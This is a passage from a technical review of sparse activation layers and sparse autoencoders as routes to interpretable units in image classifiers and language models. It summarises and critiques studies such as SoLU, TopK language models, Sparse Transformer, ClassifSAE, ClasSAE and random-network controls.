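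With 10,000 units, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.71 to 0.81, or to 0.87 when combined with EWC. The original SDMLP with EWC had reached 0.86, so the gain over that combination is small. On CIFAR-100, Xue and colleagues report an improvement from 0.32 to 0.43, but Bricken and colleagues had already reported 0.43 for the unmodified layer of that size. Part of the discrepancy may come from training time, as the new experiments used 2,000 epochs per task and the old ones 500.

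Most of the benefit seems to come from copying the teacher's class scores. Accuracy was highest, at about 0.82, when class scores made up 90% of the copying loss, and fell to 0.79 when hidden units made up 90%. Restricting the hidden part of the loss to frequently used units made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 0.808 with the restriction and 0.806 without it.

Xue and colleagues also report that their method reduced the average entropy of the units from 0.99 to 0.003, which would be a huge gain in specialisation. The two numbers don't measure the same thing. The 0.99 matches the class entropy in the earlier paper, while the new formula measures how unpredictable it is whether a unit is on or off:

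$$H_i = -p_i \log p_i - (1-p_i)\log(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pictures for which unit $i$ is active. With 10 active units out of 10,000, the average $p_i$ is 0.001, and the average of $H_i$ can't exceed about 0.008 with natural logarithms. Every layer that sparse has a tiny entropy by this formula, including the original SDMLP, whatever its units respond to.

*Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) leaves even less to learn, because it uses Kanerva's fixed addresses and trains only the stored values. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) expands the output of a pretrained network into a sparse random code, much as the FlyModel does, and uses that code to send each input to specialised modules. Small add-on modules can adapt the pretrained network, but the design depends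 on the network's representations staying stable.

*Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) moves the sparsity into the extractor, applying 60% activation sparsity to the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer. This is very mild compared with silencing 99.9% of the units. In *CALM*, Nechesov and Ruponen (2025) propose a Kanerva-style memory that works alongside two transformers, one answering queries while the other retrains. They have tested only the memory so far and have yet to run their continual-learning experiments. None of these designs trains an extractor from scratch together with a very sparse layer while new classes arrive.

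### The link to sparse autoencoders

Bricken was also the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the study of sparse autoencoders in a language model. The 2025 thesis covers the memory layer in its second chapter and the autoencoder work in its fourth. Bricken presents them as two uses of sparse activity. The memory layer builds it into a network so that new learning overwrites less of what the network already learned, and the autoencoder applies it to an existing network to separate mixed features.

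The thesis concludes that sparse representations in general have these benefits, including interpretability, because their individual elements correspond to meaningful concepts. The autoencoder chapter supports this with human ratings, but the only evidence for the memory layer is the class entropy and the weight images.

In the autoencoder chapter, Bricken also argues against expecting clean units from a built-in layer. He discusses earlier attempts to separate features through a network's design, including a Top-K network by Makhzani and Frey. If a network has more useful features than units, giving each unit a single meaning would mean discarding many of those features, which usually lowers performance. Training therefore tends to mix some of the remaining features more strongly. This objection may be weaker for a memory layer with 10,000 units after an embedding of 256 numbers, because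 more features could have their own unit, but nobody has checked whether training uses the extra units that way.

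## Language models trained with sparse activations

Experiments with language models provide the evidence against expecting clean units from a built-in sparse layer. A language model is also a classifier. Its input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its last linear layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The earlier layers act as the feature extractor. In most language models these are transformer layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately.

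### One active unit at a time

Before settling on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time. These models had no superposition, because a feature can't spread over several units if only one is active, but their units were still polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes these experiments but gives no numbers, so it isn't clear what share of the units were polysemantic, or whether milder sparsity made them less so.

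They explained this with the example of four equally common features, A to D, and a single unit that is either on or off. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so dividing the probability evenly among $m$ tokens gives a loss of $\ln m$. The average loss is therefore lower for a mixed unit that fires for A and B (0.69) than for a clean one that fires for A alone (0.82).

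The paper notes only that such ties are possible, so the calculation for squared error is added here. Suppose the right token is B, so the target is (0, 1, 0, 0). A unit that fires only for A is off, and the model outputs (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The squared error is $\tfrac49 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac19 = \tfrac23$. This happens on three quarters of the inputs, so the average error is 0.5. With the mixed unit, the model outputs (½, ½, 0, 0), and the error is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$ every time.

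The tie is not a coincidence of small numbers. Suppose $N$ equally common features fall into $G$ groups, with $m_g$ features in group $g$, and the model can tell the groups apart but not the members of a group. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{ce}} = \sum_g \frac{m_g}{N}\ln m_g, \qquad L_{\text{sq}} = \sum_g \frac{m_g}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m_g}\right) = 1 - \frac{G}{N} .$$

Squared error depends only on the number of groups, while cross-entropy is lowest when the groups are equal in size. For 10,000 features and 1,000 units with one active at a time, the cross-entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ if each unit covers ten features. It is about 8.2 if 999 units cover one feature each and the last covers the other 9,001. The squared error is 0.9 in both cases.

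Unequal frequencies change the result. If A makes up 40% of the inputs and the others 20% each, the clean and mixed units have the same cross-entropy, 0.66. If A is more common than that, the clean unit has lower cross-entropy. With squared error, the clean unit has lower loss whenever A is more common than the others. Very common features could therefore get their own units even under cross-entropy, but most features a language model could usefully track are rare.

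Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to a model's architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. The example supports the weaker claim that sparsity doesn't guarantee monosemantic units when there are more useful features than units. It doesn't show how many features each unit would cover. A unit that covers two features is much easier to interpret than one that covers two hundred, and the practical question is how the units compare with those of an ordinary dense model. The calculation also assumes that only one unit is active. With 10 of 1,000 units active, there are more than $10^{23}$ possible combinations, so the model could identify a feature by its combination of units. The example doesn't show how the model would distribute features across units in that case.

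### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had already obtained a partial success in 2022, with a milder kind of sparsity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP to

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

which multiplies each value by its share of the softmax. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal spread evenly over many units shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), while a signal concentrated in one unit passes almost unchanged. The team hoped that this would push each feature into a unit of its own.

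Some of the researchers rated 60 units from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent a minute or two per unit reading passages that activated it strongly. A unit counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. The researchers suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes.

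Some of the units represented higher-order concepts. One in the middle layers fired on a number only when it was a count of people. In a one-layer model, where the MLP's units contribute directly to the token scores, a unit fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. It raised the scores of tokens typical of such strings and lowered those of common English words. A sparse layer before a classifier should likewise produce units whose effects match their names.

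With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, recovered the loss but also undoes some of the suppression. For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). Layer normalisation then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so a weak signal shared by two units reaches the next layer at the same strength as a strong one.

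Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models used this. One author sorted about a thousand passages that activated a unit for "left" and "right". After the normalisation, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with those words. This is only suggestive, because the author knew which passages were which. But the blinded raters had looked at activations before the normalisation, and the rest of the model uses the ones after it, so some of the model's information may have become harder to see.

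The team later cautioned about the rating, because a unit's strong activations can all fit one concept while its weak ones don't. A design that optimises for clean strong activations makes this more likely. The gain from 35% to 60% is evidence that architecture affects readability, but weaker evidence that the units had only one meaning.

### Units that share features by accident

Making the layer wider may not be enough to prevent mixed units. In the example with features A to D, units are mixed because there are too few of them, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, shows that mixed units can arise even when every feature could have its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same idea, works through the case of an L1 penalty, the oldest way of making a layer sparse.

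The model is a small autoencoder with $n$ features and at least as many hidden units, $m$. It sees one feature at a time and learns to reproduce it. Its loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty, and it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(WW^\top x)$. Let $W_i$ be the list of weights from feature $i$ to the hidden units, and $W_{ik}$ the weight to unit $k$. Leaving out constant factors, and ignoring interference between features, a positive weight changes at the rate

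$$\frac{dW_{ik}}{dt} = \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)W_{ik} - \lambda .$$

The first term pushes large weights up faster than small ones, while the penalty pushes all of them down equally. Weights above $\lambda/(1 - \|W_i\|^2)$ grow and the others shrink. For example, if $\lambda = 0.02$ and the squared length is 0.9, the threshold is 0.2, so a weight of 0.3 grows and one of 0.1 shrinks. The threshold rises as the squared length approaches 1, until a single unit represents the feature.

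Random starting weights largely decide which unit wins. Suppose dogs and aeroplanes both start out with their largest weight on the same unit, which has a probability of $1/m$. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one loses the unit. If the signs differ, the unit can become positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes, and the ReLU at the output removes any confusion. The model then makes no error, so training has no reason to separate them. The expected number of such units is

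$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac12 \approx \frac{n^2}{4m} .$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 units, a quarter of the layer, and about four in a layer of 4,096. The experiments covered this range and matched the formula. For the expected number of mixed units to fall below one, the layer would need more than 16,384 units, or 64 for every feature.

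This kind of sharing needs negative activations. A layer that applies ReLU before Top-K has none, so any accidental sharing there would have to arise in another way. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that this could happen when two features never occur in the same context and the rest of the network uses the context to tell them apart. The data in the toy model are also unusually favourable to sharing, because no two features ever occur together. In the discussion below the report, a reader predicted that mixed units would become much rarer if features did occur together. The research team agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide.

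*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of nuisance sharing from sharing that reflects a real relation, such as storing the days of the week in a common space because they form a cycle. A sparse layer that gave each day its own unit could lose that relation.

The toy model trains on squared error, so its mixed units also show that squared error does not guarantee clean ones. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect mixed units in sparse autoencoders as well. They arise there because two features often occur together, even if they are not positively correlated. In the toy model, by contrast, the tie between the two arrangements of features A to D depends on those features never occurring together.

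### TopK Language Models

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) returned to built-in sparsity with larger models and a more practical aim. They wanted hidden states that researchers could read like the code of a sparse autoencoder, without training an autoencoder afterwards. When a separately trained autoencoder has no unit for a concept, either the autoencoder or the language model may be the cause. Building sparsity into the language model avoids this ambiguity because there is no separate autoencoder.

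The models follow the design of Llama, a family of language models from Meta. They have 8, 16 or 24 layers, and each layer passes a vector of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. In all but the last two layers, Top-K keeps only the 64 largest numbers, which is about 6% of the smaller vector or 3% of the larger one. The last two layers stay dense so that the sparse units don't feed the classifier directly. In an 8-layer model, making those two layers sparse as well raised perplexity from 16.1 to 19.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. A value of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

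The team phases the sparsity in during training. If $f(x)$ is the ordinary activation and $M(x)$ is a mask with 1 for the 64 winners and 0 elsewhere, each layer outputs

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha) f(x) \odot M(x) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $\alpha$ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of the 20,000 training steps. Halfway down, a losing unit with an activation of 0.6 still passes on 0.3. Bricken's memory layer lowers $k$ instead, which removes losing units one group at a time. Both schedules let units learn before the competition excludes them.

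The sparse models predicted held-out text worse than the dense ones, and the gap widened with depth.

| Layers | Dense, width 1,024 | Top-K, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | Top-K, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 11.22 | 12.32 |
| 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 9.89 | 11.77 |
| 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |

At 24 layers, the difference in cross-entropy is 0.24 for the narrower model and 0.22 for the wider one. At both widths, the 24-layer sparse model did worse than the 8-layer dense model. Extra width helped more than extra depth. An 8-layer sparse model with a width of 3,072 reached 10.91, slightly better than the dense one with a width of 2,048.

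The number of active units explains only part of the sparse model's higher perplexity. Raising $k$ from 64 to 512 in the 8-layer model, so that half the hidden state stayed active, lowered perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81, compared with 14.67 for the dense model. This may be because Top-K acts on the hidden state itself, so later layers can't easily recover information that an earlier layer discarded.

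The benchmark results of Takahashi and colleagues don't support their claim that sparsity "does not materially degrade language-model performance." On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 64% to 33% in the largest model. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it fell from 37% to 28%. Both tests normally offer four options, so the sparse model did only a little better than guessing. Results on other tests were closer, and the narrower 24-layer model gained two points at predicting the last word of a passage. The accuracies reported for different $k$ are of little use because the $k = 8$ row repeats the $k = 64$ row, and the $k = 128$ row repeats the dense model's.

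### How readable the TopK models are

To measure how specialised the units are, the team computed token entropy, which is like class entropy but uses vocabulary tokens instead of classes. In the 24-layer dense models, it averaged above 9 in the first layers and 8 to 9 near the output. In the sparse layers, it averaged 6 to 7.

If the logarithm is natural, an entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to a unit that responds equally to between 400 and 1,100 of the 32,000 tokens. That is more selective than the dense units but still far from one concept. Much of the drop could come from sparsity alone. In the wider model, 64 of 2,048 units are active, or 1/32. A unit that responded equally to a random 1/32 of the vocabulary would cover 1,000 tokens and have an entropy of $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, whatever those tokens meant.

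The second measure, semantic entropy, is supposed to capture meaning, and a lower score is meant to indicate a more coherent unit. It takes the tokens that strongly activate a unit, computes the similarity of every pair of token embeddings, sorts the similarities into 1,000 bins and calculates the entropy, giving frequent tokens more weight. Dense units scored 4.3 to 4.4 and sparse ones 3.0 to 3.7. But the measure depends on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are. Ten equally unrelated tokens would score very low because every pair of different tokens would fall in the same bin. A unit with few strong tokens also has few pairs to spread over the bins, so a sparser unit can score better without being more coherent.

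Token-based measures also have difficulty with words that have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that when a unit appears to mix concepts, this may partly reflect a shared word form. A unit that responds only to the word "bank", for both money and rivers, has very low token entropy even though it covers two concepts. A concept-based measure could classify the same unit as polysemantic.

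To test causation, the team selected units with low semantic entropy, named each after the tokens that activated it most, and added a constant to its activation while the model continued "Once upon a time". The published continuations cover work, numbers, history and science. Boosting the history unit produced a passage about the Romans and Greeks, while boosting the number unit produced little except number words and stray prepositions. These examples show that single units can shift the output toward the concepts they were named for. The team gives no success rate or count of units that did nothing useful, so the examples don't show how common this is.

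The paper claims interpretability comparable to that of sparse autoencoders, but it compares the entropies only with those of dense models. It includes no autoencoder trained on the same data, no human ratings, and no comparison of steering through the two kinds of unit. Its most distinctive result is that one dimension came to respond to "work" during training, at first only in the lower layers and later in nearly all of them. The team could follow this dimension because the position of a unit stays fixed. This is harder with autoencoders, since separate training runs may find different features.

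### Sparse weights and sparse adapters

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mainly made the connections sparse rather than the activations. They trained models on Python code with as few as one in a thousand weights non-zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Activation sparsity was mild, with one unit in four active. For 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they removed everything a model didn't need and counted the remaining connections. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss. Some units had a single meaning across the whole training data, but others did not, especially in harder tasks. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability. The models need 100 to 1,000 times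 as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability.

Adding a small sparse part to an existing model takes less compute than training a whole sparse model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to a frozen weight matrix. An ordinary LoRA adapter has no natural units, because $BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$ for any invertible $M$, so the units between the two matrices can be recombined without changing the output. TopKLoRA computes $B\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax))$, up to a constant, and its output stays the same only if the units are reordered or rescaled. This gives individual units a definite role, though not necessarily a meaningful one. Training uses only the task's loss, so the tendency toward mixed units should apply here too when that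 loss is cross-entropy.

### Eight active units out of 8,192

The best evidence that built-in sparsity helps dates from October 2026. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by an AI model. Each has five layers and a hidden state of 256 numbers. Unlike Takahashi and colleagues, they apply Top-K inside the MLP and leave the hidden state dense:

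$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\right) .$$

The models differ in MLP width and in the number of active units. The main model has 8,192 MLP units per layer, 32 times the size of the hidden state, and keeps eight of them active, or 0.1%. Its training loss is cross-entropy, so it directly tests the objection from the example with four features.

To score interpretability, the team took 100 random units and had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, describe each one from the passages that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to decide which of 20 new passages activated the unit. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. This is a stronger test than entropy because the description has to predict what the unit does on new examples.

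| Model | Units per layer | Active units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Sparsity accounts for most of the improvement and extra width for some of it. The sparse model needs eight times as many MLP units as the dense one with the same loss. The test may somewhat favor the sparse model, because the new passages that activated a unit were more likely to activate it strongly. The score therefore reflects weak activations less, and those were where SoLU fell short.

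Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random units by hand and found a recognisable concept in each. One responded to verbs of planning, one to loud sounds and one to the moral at the end of a story. The last is a higher-order concept. Most units were simpler, and the team describes them as specialising in surface patterns, characters' states and conventions of storytelling. Children's stories contain relatively few concepts, so 8,192 units may be enough to represent most of them separately. It is unclear whether the same would hold for a model trained on the whole web.

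Interventions also showed that some units affect the model's predictions. When a story about a hungry boy looking for something to eat is cut off before "eat", the model predicts that word with a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 MLP units and setting the others to zero preserved 95% of that probability, and silencing those 11 cut it to a fifth. Setting a unit for hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, keeping 50 units or fewer preserved 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

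Across the 35 models, a simple formula predicted the loss well:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015} ,$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP as a multiple of the hidden state and $K$ is the number of active units. Going from 64 active units to eight raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider cancels this out. Widening has a limit, though. With 8,192 units and eight active, 3.5% of the units were dead. With 16,384 units, 23% were, even though the team reset inactive units every 1,000 steps.

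The team also used the model to observe how mixed units form, by training a dense MLP with 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. A typical dense unit drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse units. One dense unit combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words that follow "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The dense MLP was trained on squared error, which evidently doesn't keep features separate in a narrow, dense layer.

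Finally, because the sparse layer's units are known, researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. The layer's output is exactly a sum of eight vectors from a list of 8,192, which matches the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on these outputs, with the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. The cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest one in the autoencoder's dictionary averaged 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which has the same structure but predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder still reconstructed the outputs fairly accurately, with a normalised error of 0.038, so a low reconstruction error is not good evidence that an autoencoder has found the units the network uses.

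## Sparse autoencoders as the layer before the classifier

A designer can add a sparse layer to a trained network by freezing the feature extractor, training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its embeddings, and then training a linear classifier on the SAE's units. The SAE is trained on squared error, which puts less pressure on it to mix features than cross-entropy puts on a sparse layer built into the network.

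Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct a layer well and still miss the layer's true units. That matters less when the SAE's units are the classifier's only input, because the classifier then bases its decisions on those units and their weights, whether or not the extractor uses the same units internally. The explanation is still useless if nobody can tell what the units mean, so most of the research is about whether people can interpret them.

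### The first ratings

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP units and compared the SAE units with the MLP units. They studied one SAE with 4,096 units in detail. Adam Jermyn, a team member, scored units of both kinds without knowing which kind each one was.

The ratings of SoLU models had relied on strong activations. This time the team divided the range from zero to each unit's strongest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn formed a hypothesis about the unit and scored each interval by how well the hypothesis fitted, how specific it was, and whether it also fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely. The scores cover 412 intervals from 162 units. The median ordinary unit scored 0 because Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median SAE interval scored 12, and the team regarded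 anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

Anthropic's language model Claude gave similar results on a larger sample. Claude described each unit from examples, then used the description to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE units and 58% for ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

These differences are large, but they come from one small model, and the human test had only one rater. The team left out 460 of the 4,096 units because they fired for fewer than one example in a million or never fired. Weak activations also fitted the hypotheses less well than strong ones, so some mixing may remain in the weak activations.

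In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They used automated scores to compare 150 SAE units with 150 directions of each of four other kinds: the model's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. As in Korznikov and colleagues' later test, a language model described each unit or direction and then used that description to predict its activity on new text, but here the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

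SAE units did clearly better than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. That is discouraging for this design, because a sparse layer before a classifier takes its input from the end of the extractor. The team suggests that late units may represent more complex things, and may be best described by their effect on the output, which was not available to the model that wrote the descriptions. One late unit, for example, responds to text inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely.

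### Training the code and the classifier together

An SAE trained only to reconstruct its input may use its units to represent variation unrelated to the classes. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* tries to correct this with ClassifSAE, which adds a classifier during training. ClassifSAE is meant to explain a language model that already classifies text.

The SAE reads one vector per text, the model's hidden state at the token just before its answer. In models such as BERT, which don't generate text, it reads a special token that summarises the input. Top-K leaves 10 units active. A small classifier sees only a chosen subset of the units and learns to reproduce the language model's answer, while the remaining units help with reconstruction. The loss has three parts:

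$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad L_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin I_j} |z_j^{(i)}| .$$

$L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the reconstruction error plus a term that revives dead units. $L_{\text{class}}$ is cross-entropy against the language model's answer, which may differ from the true label. In $L_{\text{sparse}}$, the set $I_j$ holds the 10% of texts in the batch that activate unit $j$ most, and the unit is penalized for responding to any others. In a batch of 200, each unit can therefore respond to 20 texts without penalty. This term limits the number of texts per unit, in addition to the Top-K limit on units per text.

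The limit also discourages units that copy a label. In a task with two equally common labels, such a unit would respond to half the texts, which is five times the limit. This favors splitting each class into smaller groups. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the team found separate units for technology corporations and for cybersecurity and spam.

The experiments cover news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment, using seven language models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. They compare ClassifSAE with a plain Top-K SAE, independent component analysis and two earlier concept-extraction methods, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept. Each method looked for 20 concepts. The results below are averaged over all the models and datasets.

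| Method | Answers preserved | Answers changed by removing a concept | Coherence | Texts that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Top-K SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

"Answers preserved" is the share of texts for which the language model gives the same answer after the team replaces its hidden state with the reconstruction. The next column covers only texts in which the removed concept was active. Coherence is the average similarity between texts that activate the same concept, measured with a separate text encoder. An average pair of texts scores 0.

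ClassifSAE's concepts were about twice as coherent as the plain SAE's and influenced answers about twice as much. HI-Concept's concepts had even more influence because its loss directly rewards it, but each was active for half the texts. In further tests, ClassifSAE's added classifier increased its concepts' influence, and its activation limit increased their coherence. The paper reports that ClassifSAE had the highest coherence for every combination of model and dataset, but in the paper's averages for the largest model, ConceptSHAP scored 0.39 and ClassifSAE 0.37.

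The team designed the coherence score to avoid using human raters. It measures how similar a unit's texts are, but not whether a person could say what they have in common. It probably also favours subject matter over more abstract properties such as sarcasm, because a text encoder may represent sarcastic tweets about football and about taxes quite differently.

### Tying units to classes

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) assign classes to every unit while the SAE is training. Their SAE has 16,384 units and works on ImageNet embeddings from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. Alongside the SAE, they train a table $M$ with a row for each unit and a column for each of the 1,000 classes. An entry near 1 means that the class is assigned to the unit. Units can be assigned 40 classes each on average, but the split is learned, so one unit may have a single class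 and another a hundred.

The score of a class is the share of active units that claim it. If $A$ is the set of active units for a picture and $k$ is their number,

$$s_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in A} M_{ic} .$$

If five units are active and the table links four of them to zebra, zebra scores 0.8. The loss combines reconstruction error with a reward for giving the correct class a higher score than the others. Training can increase the reward by changing the table or which units the SAE activates. The class with the highest score is the prediction, so the design needs no separate classifier.

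| SAE | Variance explained | Units ever active | Accuracy | Match with new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Top-K | 0.973 | 71% | 0.2% | 0.41 |
| L1 penalty | 0.899 | 67% | 76.0% | 0.56 |
| ClasSAE, soft gradient | 0.934 | 100% | 75.0% | 0.82 |
| ClasSAE, hard selection | 0.910 | 100% | 78.9% | 0.85 |
| ClasSAE, L1 penalty | 0.864 | 100% | 79.9% | 0.85 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 52% | 0.1% | 0.02 |

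The last column compares each unit's claims with the classes that activate it in pictures the SAE didn't train on. For the ordinary SAEs, the team calculated the table of claims after training. The class signal makes reconstruction worse but keeps every unit in use, and the shuffled version confirms that the gain comes from real class structure. Batch Top-K's 0.2% accuracy shows only that counting claims fails to extract the class from its units. A trained linear classifier could weight the units freely and would probably do far better.

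Whether a ClasSAE unit gives a reason for a classification or only repeats the label depends on what its classes have in common. A unit that claims zebras, tigers and tabby cats might respond to stripes, which would be a reason to answer "zebra", while one that claims only zebras merely copies the label. The average of 40 claims suggests that many units claim several classes, which favours the method. But the table lists only the classes, so someone must still look at the pictures to find out what they share, and the training doesn't require the shared feature to be one a person would recognise. The paper shows heat maps for a few units that claim Siamese cats or Staffordshire terriers, but its main experiments include no human ratings.

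The explanations are also long. About 380 units are active for each picture, and on average about 655 are associated with each class. The team tested how concentrated a class is by removing the units most closely tied to it and measuring how much more this worsened results for that class than for the others. Removing 20 units had an effect of 0.08 in the soft-gradient version and 0.45 in the Batch Top-K SAE. Removing 600 had an effect of 0.51 in the soft-gradient version and 0.05 in the Batch Top-K SAE. ClasSAE therefore makes it easy to erase a whole class cleanly, which is useful for unlearning, but it doesn't provide a short list of reasons. On this evidence, its units can be reliably matched to classes, but they still need to be explained.

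### A classifier for pathology slides

The plain arrangement, with a frozen extractor, an SAE and a linear classifier, already has a medical application. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, used it to detect breast cancer metastases and prostate cancer in microscope slides. A slide is too large to process at once, so the encoder embeds it in small patches. The SAE converts each embedding into a code of 2,048 units, and the classifier adds up the codes:

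$$y_c = \sum_i \sum_p w_{ci}\, a_p\, z_{pi} + b_c .$$

Here $z_{pi}$ is the activity of unit $i$ in patch $p$, $a_p$ is the importance the network gives the patch, and $w_{ci}$ is the unit's weight for class $c$. Because the score is a sum, the team can state exactly how much each unit contributed.

On average, 10 units were active per patch, and only 74 were ever active across 7.7 million patches. Many units were therefore dead, but the team could inspect all the remaining ones. A pathologist judged 75% of the units found in the breast cancer slides and 86% of those in the prostate slides to be monosemantic. These judgments are weaker evidence than Jermyn's ratings because the prototypes for each unit were its ten most strongly activating patches, and the team reports no blind comparison with ordinary units.

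Accuracy was 90.7% on the breast cancer slides and 91.6% on the prostate slides, two to three points below the best conventional model. Three of the ten most influential units for the prostate slides responded to blur or tissue edges, which have no diagnostic value. The team turned off the units that responded to such artefacts and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose to 92.6% on the breast cancer slides and stayed the same on the prostate slides. To make this kind of correction, a person only has to recognise the bad units, which is easier than understanding all of them.

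### Readable units from random networks

Automated scores provide much of the evidence that SAE units are readable, but they can be just as high when the underlying network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. For the random versions, they randomised all the weights while keeping their mean and variance, randomised everything except the trained token embeddings, or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every token.

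A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 units from each SAE. It then used each description to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the unit. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In small models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

That fits an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting SAE units responded to a single token, and the team couldn't find a convincing description for the others.

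Random networks can produce readable units because their input already has a sparse structure. Suppose each input is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse code with different directions. An SAE may recover that code in either case. A unit for the word "dog" is easy to describe and gets a high score, although the network has learned nothing about dogs.

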